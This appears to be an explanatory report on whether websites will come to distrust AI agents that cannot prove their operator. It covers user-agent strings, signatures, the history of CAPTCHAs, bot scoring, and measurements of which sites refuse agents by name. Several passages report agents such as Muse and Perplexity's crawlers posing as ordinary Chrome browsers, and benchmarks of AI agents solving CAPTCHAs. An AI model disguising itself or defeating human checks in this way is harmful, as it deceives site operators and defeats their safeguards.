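# Will the internet come to distrust AI agents that cannot prove who runs them, and who would be shut out?

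## What counts as an unauthenticated agent?

An AI agent is software that takes instructions from a person, uses an AI model to work out the steps, and acts on websites for that person, such as by searching for a flight, filling in a form, logging in to an account or paying. Websites have had automated visitors since the first search engines, but most were crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk for their owner, for instance to build a search index or train a model. *The age of agents*, which Lee wrote in August 2025 for Cloudflare, a company that filters visitors for many websites, distinguishes agents from crawlers by whom they work for. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot does one repetitive job for OpenAI, while an agent looking for a cheap return flight to New York works for the person who wants to fly.

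An agent is unauthenticated to a website if the site has no evidence of its operator (the company or person that runs it) beyond the agent's own word. This includes agents that give no name, agents that give a true name without proof, and impostors. An unauthenticated agent is not necessarily malicious. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud detection, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it recorded between July and September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose benefits from a high number, but even if the true figure were much lower, unauthenticated agents would still be the norm.

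### One booking, four parties

A user might ask Muse, Meta's personal agent, to book a table for four on Friday. Muse runs on Meta's cloud servers, so Meta is the operator. The restaurant's booking site uses a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose servers sit in front of many websites and can filter their visitors. Muse opens the booking page, parses the HTML, guesses which button confirms the reservation and generates a click. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes agents using pages meant for people in this way.

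Meta can know almost everything about this errand because it has the user's account, the wording of her request and every page the agent opened. If the booking fails, though, Meta has only the error page as evidence of why.

The CDN receives the request first, along with its network address and headers. If the CDN adds a script to the page, it can also detect how the browser draws graphics and how the pointer moves. Unlike the restaurant, it can compare the visit with traffic at many other sites. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare alone, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. But the CDN never receives the user's instruction or any proof that there is a user.

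The restaurant sees whatever the CDN lets through and the contents of the form. It can use the phone number to look up whether this customer failed to turn up last time, but it cannot tell whether the person named on the form asked for the table. The user sees a chat window, and if the CDN turned her agent away, she may learn only that the booking did not work.

VPNs, like agents, hide the visitor from a website, but site owners who disliked VPNs could block them and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that this remedy fails once most traffic comes through agents, because the site would then be blocking most of its customers. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) points out that the company gives neither a figure for current agent traffic nor a date by which agents would carry most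 traffic. Cloudflare also sells the tools it recommends. Its argument that agents hide the customer from the site holds despite these concerns.

There is a small test of what a website actually receives. Tom Loosemore runs WhenIsBins, a British site for looking up rubbish-collection days, and in early October 2026 he sent Muse and a human through the same lookup. Loosemore (2026), in *How Agents Show Up*, reports that in five browser sessions Muse looked like Chrome 153 on desktop Linux, with no header, token or signature to name it. Its requests came from home internet connections in Southern California, on four different networks, while its language and time zone matched Loosemore's own in Britain. The graphics gave it away: Muse's browser drew them in software, and every human device reported a real graphics card. (This was one Muse account over three days, and he calls the research quick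 and dirty.)

When Muse was left to choose its own method, it skipped the browser and used the site's API, the interface for programs. It named itself there, as requested in the API's guide. Not naming itself in the browser therefore looks like a design choice that Meta could reverse. According to Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, Meta's engineering post on Muse describes the browsing as the user's own activity. On that view, there is no second party for the restaurant to know about.

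### The traditional signs of identity

Every browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a line of text that names the browser and usually the operating system. Nothing verifies this line, so anyone can copy it. Muse passed for an ordinary Chrome browser, and malicious bots pose as trusted AI tools, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*. An agent that names itself as an AI agent in the string is a declared agent, and a website that admits agents based on that declaration will also admit impostors.

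Published address ranges are harder to fake. An operator lists the network addresses from which its programs connect, and the website compares each visitor's address with the list. A sender who forges an address gains little, because the website's reply goes to the real owner of the address and the connection never completes. A match therefore counts as weak authentication, tying the request to a company's machines, which may also carry other customers' traffic. The method doesn't work for programs that connect through household internet connections. Loosemore's first rule for spotting Muse looked for Chrome on Linux at Cloudflare's or Fastly's addresses, but failed to detect it. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, found that Meta's public page on its crawlers offered only address checks at the end of October 2026, and that Muse was not among the five programs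 listed there.

Robots.txt, often mentioned alongside these, carries information the other way, from the website to the program. The file lists the pages that particular programs should leave alone. It identifies each program only by the name it reports, so it cannot establish who is making a request. Weiss and colleagues class it as a voluntary standard. It does not block a crawler that ignores it or uses a name it does not mention.

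The newer alternative is a cryptographic signature on each request, which an impostor cannot produce without the operator's secret key. Meta has signed some of Muse's requests since about 12 October, according to Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot management (services that detect automated visitors and then admit, test, slow or block them). Segura saw relatively few signed requests. A signature helps only at websites that check it, so the same agent can be authenticated at one website and unauthenticated at another.

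### Stating, proving, being allowed, acting for someone

"Identity" is used for several different things in this debate, which the booking example can help distinguish. Muse's name in a request's user-agent string is a claim of identity. Authentication is proof of that claim, in this case a valid signature from Meta. Permission is the restaurant's decision about whether to take bookings from agents at all, and it may well refuse an agent whose signature is valid. Delegation is the user's grant to the agent of limited authority to act for her, such as booking for four on Friday and accepting a cancellation fee of up to £20 a head.

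*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, treats authenticating the agent and authenticating the user as separate problems. A service needs both, plus a record of what the user agreed to, before it can decide whether to allow an action. Meta's signature authenticates the agent, but the restaurant still doesn't know who asked for the table or whether she accepted the fee.

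The opposite gap is probably more common. If a user gives an agent her password, the site accepts the login and lets the agent do everything she could do herself, without detecting that an agent is present. South calls this impersonation and wants to replace it with delegated authority, in which the agent proves what it is allowed to do and remains distinguishable from the user. Similarly, a group of large banks says in its principles for commerce through agents that everyone in a transaction should know that an agent is involved and for whom it acts (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*). Signing by operators would show that an agent is involved but would not establish for whom it acts.

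More than one party can be said to run an agent. Cloudflare's category of signed agents covers agents that end users direct and that Cloudflare recognises by their signatures. According to Lee, the signature comes from the infrastructure or remote browsing platform that the agent uses. Browserbase, which supplies browsers to AI applications, was in the first group of signed agents. Its signature identifies Browserbase, but may not identify the start-up whose agent is using the browser.

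### Hosted agents and local agents

Muse and OpenAI's dots are hosted agents, which means a company runs the computer or browser that visits the website. That company could sign the requests, publish its addresses and answer complaints. IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents* explains that OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, runs on the user's own hardware instead. A local agent like this connects to websites without going through a company's servers, and its user is also its operator.

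A company may still supply the model. Loosemore ran a single OpenClaw installation with four different models in turn. But the model's supplier does not send the request to the restaurant and is in a poor position to vouch for it. The person running the agent is a private individual at home, like an ordinary visitor with a browser. Websites have not usually required proof of identity from people who want to read a menu, so if they required it of local agents, they would be asking more of a person who used an agent than if she visited the site herself.

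Websites cannot always tell hosted agents from local ones, and the distinction itself is not always clear. Loosemore notes that when a user runs Muse from the Mac app, its traffic can leave through her own connection, so the address, language and time zone all agree. The payments company Block designed Goose, an open-source tool, to run locally, yet it was among Cloudflare's first signed agents.

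### How much of the traffic is automated

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) says that automated traffic makes up more than half of what reaches the sites on its network, and that agents are the fastest-growing part. On 3 June the chief executive, Matthew Prince, had put the automated share at 57.4%, PPC Land reported; in March he had not expected automated traffic to overtake human traffic until 2027. By a press briefing on 27 August the share was about 60%, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. These percentages count requests for web pages, not all internet activity, which includes video, games and email, as VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out.

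They are not shares of agents either. Much automated traffic comes from crawlers, and among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for AI training. Most of the available numbers for agents are growth rates, and they differ widely. Cloudflare reported at the August briefing that agent traffic had risen about 1,700% in a year, an eighteenfold increase. Abu-Fadel reports that AI agent traffic on DataDome's network rose 41.5% in the third quarter, to nearly 25 billion requests. At that rate, it would quadruple in a year. The two companies monitor different websites and measured different periods, so both rates may be right, but neither supports a confident projection.

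All of these counts are probably too low for agents. Detectors register automation that identifies itself or matches a known signature, as Fortune (2026) noted, and they count an agent as human if it browses convincingly like a person.

Two companies account for most of the agent traffic that detectors recognise. According to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026), HUMAN Security, another detection firm, attributed 89% of agent requests in October 2026 to Meta and OpenAI, and 59% to Meta's Muse alone. If Meta signed every Muse request tomorrow, more than half of the agent traffic in HUMAN's count would carry proof of its operator, without any website changing its rules. Websites that demanded proof would then lose far fewer customers, and the agents shut out would mostly be small ones.

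### Degrees of distrust

A website that distrusts an agent can watch it, test it, limit it to some actions or block it. Each response hinders the agent more than the one before.

| Step | Reading a menu | Logging in | Paying a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | The site serves the page and logs an agent's visit | The login works and the account record shows an agent | The payment goes through with a note that an agent made it |
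| Tested | The visitor must pass a puzzle or browser check | The site sends a code to the user's phone | The user must confirm with her bank |
| Limited | The site serves some pages and withholds others | The agent can view bookings but not change account details | The agent can hold a table but not pay |
| Refused | The site returns an error page | The site rejects even a correct password | The site or bank declines the payment |

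Site owners can already choose some of these steps as settings. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for personal agents on 4 November. Owners can see which agents visit and can choose to block some of them only on pages with advertising, which counts as a limit as the table defines it.

A website distrusts an agent *for being unauthenticated* only if it would treat an authenticated agent better for the same action. A shop that refuses every outside agent, signed or unsigned, does so for some other reason. On this scale, a site requires authentication when it limits or refuses agents that lack it. Monitoring or testing those agents does not count as requiring authentication, but a test that no agent can pass counts as refusal.

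The forecast question then comes in three parts, each with a horizon of the end of 2028.

Will most large websites limit or refuse agents that read public pages without proving who runs them, or will they stop at watching and testing? Most known agent traffic goes to public pages, with product and search pages receiving 85% of the agent requests in HUMAN's October count. A shop that wrongly refuses these agents turns away people who were about to buy.

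Will most large websites with customer accounts limit or refuse unauthenticated agents at login, even when the agents have the right password? AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, according to DataDome figures in Rijo (2026), *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. Operators may have an incentive not to identify their agents at this stage. Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* predicts that agents will identify themselves at checkout to get payments through, but not at login, where being recognized would get them stopped.

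Will the main card networks and payment companies limit or refuse purchases by agents that cannot prove who runs them, regardless of what individual shops prefer? A few of these firms could set terms for a very large number of websites at once, so the answer could change much faster for payments than for reading or logging in.

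## Why did tests for telling people from bots stop being enough?

A website has to spot automated visitors before it can limit or refuse them. For about two decades the usual tool was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that most people can solve and programs supposedly cannot. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's test, a human judge questions a computer and a person and tries to work out which is which, whereas in a CAPTCHA the judge is a computer.

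### Warped letters and scanned words

Websites first wanted tests to tell people from bots because programs were abusing their services on a large scale. In November 1999, Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and MIT students wrote a rival program. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and every other school got fewer than 1,000. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) describes this poll and reports that other programs were signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute. Von Ahn, Blum and Langford had all worked on the first Carnegie Mellon CAPTCHAs in 2000. One of these, EZ-Gimpy, showed a single distorted word from a list of 850, according to notes from Rutgers University, and was adopted by Yahoo, which had a problem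 with automated sign-ups.

These tests assumed that software could not read warped, cluttered text as well as a person. The inventors borrowed their reasoning from cryptography, where breaking a code means solving an unsolved mathematical problem. Anyone who wanted a million email accounts would first have to advance AI research, which the inventors also considered a good outcome. By the time their article appeared, another group already had a program that passed Yahoo's test more than 80% of the time.

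That was far more than an attacker needed. A program can easily try again, so researchers considered a CAPTCHA broken if software passed even 5% of the time. The figure comes from *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues that introduced a tougher test using words from scanned books and newspapers. Each visitor saw two words. One had a known answer and served as the test. Text-recognition software had failed to read the other, and the visitor's answer helped to digitise the page. The test relied on faded, badly scanned print staying harder for software to read than letters warped by a computer. People passed 96.1% of the time and took about 13 seconds. Programs that could read over 90% of some other CAPTCHAs failed on every one of these.

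The tests worked for a few years, partly because websites could change their puzzles faster than programmers could rewrite their solvers. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested a program that got 18% of the late-2009 reCAPTCHA images right, against 75–90% for people. reCAPTCHA then changed its images, and nobody updated the program. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a solver with 30% accuracy that cost $10,000 to write would need 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than paying people to solve the puzzles.

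The larger weakness was that bot operators could pay people to solve the puzzles. By 2010 several services sold human solutions for as little as $1 per thousand. A solved puzzle showed that a person had solved it, but that person could be a stranger earning less than a tenth of a cent, while a program did everything before and after.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and its own researchers later showed that software could read the distorted text. They had built the software to read house numbers in street photographs, and *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reported that it also read the hardest reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. In *Are you a robot?*, Shet (2014) acknowledged on Google's behalf that distorted text alone was no longer a dependable test.

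### Pictures, a tick box and a score

The replacement asked visitors to tick a box saying that they were not robots. The tick itself proved very little, so software in the background examined how visitors behaved before, during and after it. Only doubtful cases got a puzzle, which might ask them to pick out all the photographs of cats. The design worked only if it was hard for a program to label photographs and to pass for a person's browser with a person's history. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) report in *Dazed & Confused* that programs defeated both checks in 2016.

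Google's next version removed the puzzle. Liu (2018), in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, wrote that about half of users were already getting through with a single click. A website could now get an invisible score for each visitor and decide what to do with it.

Websites kept the picture grids as a fallback for visitors with poor scores, but software can now solve them. The program described in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) solved 100% of the picture puzzles on Google's demonstration page, where earlier attempts had managed 68–71%. It often had to solve several puzzles to get through, but not significantly more than people did. Google's system stopped the program when it kept returning from one network address. After 20 successful runs, the system gave it about 200 puzzles in a row, and the researchers gave up. By then the system relied mostly on the visitor's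 address and browsing history to detect bots, and very little on the pictures.

### People against programs

The most useful comparison of people and programs is *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Irvine. They checked which tests 200 popular websites used, then paid 1,400 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. They compared these people's results with the best results for programs they could find in earlier papers.

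| Test | People: time | People: success | Programs: time | Programs: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3–5 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | no figure | 5.3 s | 96% |

Some of the human figures understate how well people did. For distorted text, "success" means that people who saw the same image typed the same thing, and the rate rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. For the tick box, the figure matches the share of people whom Google let through without a picture puzzle, so it reflects how suspicious Google was more than how skilled people were. The programs' lead on reCAPTCHA pictures is also small. But a CAPTCHA works only if people do much better than programs, and they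 don't in any row that has figures for both.

Researchers had built each of those programs for one kind of puzzle. An AI agent encounters puzzles during other tasks and must solve whatever kind appears. Until recently, agents were bad at this. According to *CaptchaMind* (2026), the best ones solved only about 40% of a varied benchmark from 2025. In March 2026, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reported a score of 56.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a different set. Special training raised the score of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from 39.3% to 84.2% on the same set.

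By June the best general agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90.0% on a third benchmark. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of simulated CAPTCHA. The three benchmarks use different puzzles, so the rise from 40% to 90% doesn't measure how fast agents improved, but it is hard to doubt that they did.

Song and colleagues also ran a stricter version, on eight of the ten kinds, that counted a right answer only if the clicks and drags behind it looked like genuine solving. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%. At least for the models of early 2026, movement was a better sign of a person than right answers were. The test pages were simulations and left out much of what a commercial detector would check. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test, so the gap has probably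 narrowed.

Even a 45% pass rate is nine times the old threshold for calling a CAPTCHA broken. In 2010 many forums blocked an address after five to seven failures, but a program that passes 45% of the time would fail five times in a row only about one time in twenty. An agent booking a single table for a customer would fail its first puzzle more often than not, so puzzles this hard would frustrate many honest agents while barely slowing a spammer.

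### What the tests cost people

These puzzles annoy people and take up their time. *Dazed & Confused* followed more than 3,600 people through a real account system at Irvine over 13 months, and 40% found the picture version annoying, against fewer than 10% for the tick box. Searles and colleagues estimate that people worldwide have spent 819 million hours on the puzzles, equivalent to $6.1 billion of unpaid work. This estimate is rough, as it appears to assume 100 million sessions a day since 2010, four years before the tick box existed.

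Websites also lose visitors who give up on the puzzles. In the Irvine study that compared people with programs, 174 of the 574 people who began a follow-up test quit before the end, although they were being paid. Each person faced ten puzzles, so an online shop that uses only one should not expect to lose 30% of its customers. People who were given the puzzles while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up just to solve CAPTCHAs. Older people also took longer to solve them, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or about four and a half seconds more at 70 than at 20.

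CAPTCHAs shut out some disabled people. According to W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the body that sets web standards, distorted-text puzzles require blind, partially sighted and dyslexic users to do what they are least able to do. W3C's accessibility guidelines normally require a text description for every meaningful image, but describing a CAPTCHA would give away the answer. The guidelines therefore exempt CAPTCHAs if the site offers a version that relies on another sense, usually hearing.

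The audio versions of these tests are often hard to understand. In an early trial of Hotmail's, none of the four listeners could understand it, though all had good hearing. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither the visual nor the audio version, which von Ahn and colleagues called an open problem in 2004. Programs learned to pass the audio tests too. Researchers at the University of Maryland beat Google's 90% of the time using Google's own speech recognition. Adding noise would hold programs off for a while, but it would also shut out more of the people who need the audio.

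W3C welcomed tests that require no action from visitors, and tokens that verify them with very little effort. It also warned that some of these tests work by collecting a great deal of data that people might prefer to keep private.

### How a detector scores a visitor

Bot management services now rely mainly on these invisible tests, which use three kinds of evidence. Network evidence includes the visitor's address and how many requests have come from it. Browser evidence includes cookies, screen size, the user-agent string and the way the machine draws graphics, which together form a "fingerprint" that can distinguish one machine from many others. Behavioural evidence is what the visitor does on the page, especially with the mouse. The service combines all this into a score, and the website decides how to respond to it. It could, for instance, admit visitors with high scores, send a code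 to the phones of those in the middle and refuse the rest. The website can also add its own records, such as a customer's past orders, as Liu suggested in 2018.

Scoring visitors can also shut people out. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, and they warned that people without a convincing history could lose access to services they need. For example, someone who clears her cookies every day may look much like a new bot.

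A detector that checks only once can also miss a switch between a person and an agent. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore, August 2026) describes Cloudflare's Precursor, a script that tracks a visitor's behaviour throughout a session, including the cursor's rhythm, acceleration and corrections. In one 24-hour period, it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 sites and parts of sites. Suspicious behaviour often began mid-session, and control often passed from a person to an agent and back. For example, a shopper might browse by hand and leave the checkout to her AI assistant.

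Even a perfect detector would not settle whether a website should serve that shopper. Suppose it correctly identifies Muse as automated every time the agent visits the restaurant's booking page. A restaurant that blocks Muse for that reason turns away a party of four. If the user runs Muse through her own home connection instead, it may pass as human, although the customer and the booking are the same. Bot scores have the same limit even when the agent's owner is known. Cloudflare's own hosted browser for agents signs every request, so Cloudflare knows exactly whose it is, yet Lee reports that it always gets a bot score of 1, the value for certain automation.

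Knowing that a visitor is human also doesn't tell a website whether to welcome them. The people who solved CAPTCHAs for a tenth of a cent were human, and so are many fraudsters. Telling people from bots still helps somewhat when a website shares out something scarce, such as concert tickets or votes. But Slashdot needed to limit each reader to one vote, and confirming that a person cast every vote would not have stopped someone from voting twice.

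### From blocking bots to recognising agents

Companies that sell bot detection have changed their products accordingly. In April 2026 Google launched Cloud Fraud Defense, a successor to reCAPTCHA that still has reCAPTCHA at its core. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) says that a website can see which agents visit, using signatures where they exist and older methods where they don't. It can then allow or block them by identity, type of automation or risk score. Earlier tests asked visitors to confirm that they were not robots, but Google Cloud now promises, in *The trust platform for the agentic web*, to stop malicious scrapers while "welcoming legitimate AI agents".

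Google still tests for people. If an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the website can show a QR code and ask for a human to step in. Google calls this challenge "AI-resistant" and says it should make automated fraud uneconomic. Websites used distorted text in a similar hope, but this challenge is meant to bring in the agent's user rather than keep the agent out. An agent running while its user sleeps would therefore have to wait until the user wakes up.

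Cloudflare has gone further towards admitting visitors based on identity. Lee and Elmore distinguish risk, the chance that a particular request will do harm, from trust, which a visitor builds up through a record of good behaviour. An agent that arrives as an anonymous Chrome browser each time has no identity linking its visits, so it cannot build a record, good or bad. Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents, BotBase, provides that identity. Operators who declare themselves honestly and do not abuse the trust can earn verified status, and can lose it again.

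This is the strongest reason to expect the failure of CAPTCHAs to lead towards authentication, but it does not make authentication inevitable. A website could ignore names and judge each session by its conduct, as Precursor does, and that may be enough when a visitor only wants to read a menu.

Websites could deceive agents that don't identify themselves, which would be worse than refusing them. Lee and Elmore announced tools for late 2026 that would let site owners answer suspected bots at random, lead them through endless machine-written pages, or feed them false prices and stock levels. These tools are meant for scrapers, but a detector will sometimes mistake a shopping agent for one. The agent would then pass the false price on to its user, and neither would detect the error.

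Smaller detection firms such as HUMAN Security and DataDome have moved in the same direction, as has Arkose Labs, whose picture-rotating puzzles were among those people solved in the Irvine comparison.

All of these companies profit from the problem they describe, and Cloudflare profits both from filtering agents and from supplying tools for them. *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, by Jones, Samborski and Liao, lists a browser built for agents, a wallet for them to pay with and a system for running them, all launched in the same week of August 2026 that Cloudflare described its new defences. Google also sells both AI agents and the means to filter them.

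The evidence that puzzles fail does not depend on these sales pitches, since much of it comes from university researchers and some from Google, which had an interest in defending reCAPTCHA. The evidence for the replacements is weaker. Zhen credits Google's system with an average 51% reduction in account takeovers, but does not say which websites Google compared or over what period.

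## How often do websites refuse agents now?

In October 2026, about one in five popular websites refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software gives when it opens a page for a ChatGPT user. Those sites served the page when the same program called itself Chrome, according to *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026). ("Cloaking" means showing a program a different page from the one a person would get.) The paper reports the most careful measurement so far of how websites treat agents that name themselves.

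### One visitor, sixteen names

An agent usually differs from a person's browser in several ways, such as its name, its software and the kind of address it connects from. A website could object to any of these, so Chen and colleagues changed only the name. A single program, which copied Chrome's connection settings and headers, requested every page under 16 different names. Some belonged to on-demand fetchers, the simplest kind of agent, which open a page when a chatbot's user asks about it. Others belonged to crawlers for AI training, AI search and ordinary search. For comparison, the study also used Firefox's name, two names that automation tools send by default, and an unknown "researchbot" that no well-known company runs.

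Web pages also change on their own as advertisements rotate or headlines update. To measure this, the program requested each page as Chrome at the start, at the end and at a random point among the requests under the other 15 identities. The 18 requests for each page took a minute or two. Chen and colleagues recorded a refusal only if all three Chrome requests succeeded and the request under another identity got an error, a challenge, a block page or no response within 25 seconds.

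The sample started with the 10,000 most popular domains in the Tranco ranking. It excluded those that have no page for a person to read, refuse even Chrome, or duplicate another site, as the 137 national domains of one search engine do. That left 4,705 sites.

| Name sent with the request | Whose name it is | Popular sites that refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | An ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| researchbot | No known company | 5.7% |
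| Claude-User | Anthropic's on-demand fetcher | 17.7% |
| HeadlessChrome | Chrome running without a screen | 18.6% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's on-demand fetcher | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| python-requests | A common programming tool | 23.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% |

Chance explains very little of this. Only 0.2% of sites refused the randomly placed Chrome request, and 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred when Chen and colleagues repeated the test four or five days later. However, the measurements cover only one week, and national web filtering removed some sites from the sample.

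One in five is also close to the top of the range for on-demand fetchers. Among 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000th and one-millionth, 7.8–10.9% refused them and 3.5% refused the researchbot. Training crawlers were refused almost as often there as on popular sites, at 19.7–22.1%. ChatGPT-User was also refused less often from a home connection (16.0% of sites) and from an Australian data centre (11.9%). Those two tests covered only the home pages of a smaller set of sites, so part of the drop may come from checking fewer pages.

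### A famous name without proof

Chen and colleagues' program claimed to be ChatGPT but was not. A site that checked its address against the list OpenAI publishes would have found no match and could rightly have concluded that it was an impostor. The 21.2% refusal rate therefore applies to a program that claims to be ChatGPT without proof, and the rate for ChatGPT itself may be very different.

The Googlebot result makes this reading much more plausible. Few site owners want to disappear from Google's search results. Fewer than 1% of the sites on Cloudflare block search crawlers, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026. Yet 21.6% of popular sites refused a false Googlebot,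 slightly more than refused the false ChatGPT-User. Most of those sites presumably accept the real Googlebot and refused this one because it couldn't prove it came from Google.

Chen and colleagues could test the genuine agent for one company, Anthropic. They asked its chatbot, Claude, to open 180 pages that had blocked their imitation Claude-User. Claude's requests carried the same name but came from an address that Anthropic publishes. Claude received 77% of the pages. Anthropic's software did not fetch another 14% because of robots.txt or some other opt-out, the sites blocked only 2%, and the rest were errors.

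Applying these figures to the 17.7% of sites that refused the imitation would bring refusals down to about 4%, and more than half of those would be Anthropic's own choice. This calculation is rough because it treats pages as if they were sites and covers only one company. That company's fetcher also runs different software from the imitation, so the address may not explain the whole difference. Still, a sizeable minority of popular websites already seem to demand proof from anything that uses a well-known agent's name.

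Most websites do not demand the same proof from unfamiliar bots. The researchbot offered none either, and 94% of popular sites let it in. Chen and colleagues conclude that websites now refuse agents for identifying themselves honestly, but their data only partly support this. A start-up with an honest agent would give it its own name rather than call it ChatGPT-User, and websites would probably treat that name much like the researchbot's. An unknown name that announced an AI agent might do somewhat worse, but the test did not include one. The start-up's bigger risk is forgetting to choose a name. Common tools send "python-requests" or "HeadlessChrome" by default, and websites refused those names about as often as the false ChatGPT.

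### Where strangers do get refused

The rules of two companies' networks, Cloudflare and Akamai, account for most refusals. Sites behind them made up 49% of the sample and 75% of the refusals, and most of those refusals carried the network's own block or challenge page. Behind Cloudflare, 27% of sites refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the researchbot, which suggests blocking based on a list of AI names. Behind Akamai, the figures were 45% and 32%, which suggests rules that target anything that calls itself a bot.

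The 0.9% seems to conflict with Cloudflare's stated policy. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. The method probably explains the difference. If a site recognised the test program as automated whatever name it used, the site also refused the Chrome requests and dropped out of the sample. The 0.9% therefore includes only refusals caused by the unfamiliar name.

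Chen and colleagues measured the effect of unusual software separately, on 1,028 sites they could reach in every version of the test. Of the sites that served a full Chrome browser like the one a person uses, 10.4% refused a simpler program even when it called itself Chrome. Software is at least as big an obstacle as an unfamiliar name for an agent that does not run a full browser.

Refusals also vary by type of site:

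| Type of popular site | Sites in sample | Refused on-demand fetchers | Refused the researchbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 83 | 36.9% | 18.1% |
| Online shops | 482 | 29.3% | 11.8% |
| Government | 261 | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Finance | 198 | 22.9% | 12.1% |
| News | 766 | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| Education | 479 | 20.3% | 2.7% |
| Software and documentation | 1,326 | 11.5% | 3.4% |

Agents that book and buy would therefore meet more refusals than agents that look up documentation. The travel sample is small, and a language model sorted the sites into types from their home pages, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But shops, banks and government sites show the same tendency.

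Even among travel sites, more than four in five let in agents that could not prove who ran them. As of October 2026, public websites did not generally distrust such agents, with the partial exception of sites behind Akamai. This applies only to reading pages, because Chen and colleagues left out login, cart and search pages. An agent that could read a restaurant's menu might still be refused when it tried to book.

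### The reward for disguise

An agent can avoid many refusals by lying about its name. In the software comparison, when the simple program called itself Chrome instead of using an AI name, 61% of its refusals disappeared. From a home connection, the figure was 69%. The remaining sites refused the program under either name, so something else about it triggered those refusals.

An agent that runs a full browser gains more by using the browser's ordinary name. When Chen and colleagues had a full Chrome browser identify itself as ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of the sites refused it. All of those sites had served the same browser under its ordinary name.

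Some AI systems present themselves as ordinary browsers when they visit websites. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique text on test websites to trace which visits had supplied content to which chatbots. The chatbot Solar used content from visits labelled as Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. Muse also looked like Chrome when Loosemore watched it browse.

The incentive to disguise an agent is strongest for an operator with a famous name and no accepted way to prove it. Meta was close to this position when Muse browsed through household internet connections. If Muse had given its name, a website that checks addresses would probably have treated it as an impostor. A start-up's agent gains little from disguise at most sites, because its name seldom causes a refusal. A large operator that connects from published addresses also gains little, if Anthropic's results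 are typical.

In 2025, Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting Perplexity crawlers that identified themselves as an ordinary browser, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

A site could also send a declared agent a false page, which would give the agent a stronger reason to hide than a refusal would. So far this is rare. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of popular sites sent a noticeably different page to requests using AI names, and 2.9% did so for the researchbot, usually a shorter or plainer version. Only four sites included text addressed to AI systems that they did not send to browsers. One of them, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it sent to AI names, but not in the one it sent to browsers and Googlebot. The method would miss a site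 that sent a false page to every suspected bot regardless of name, because the test program's Chrome requests would have received the same page.

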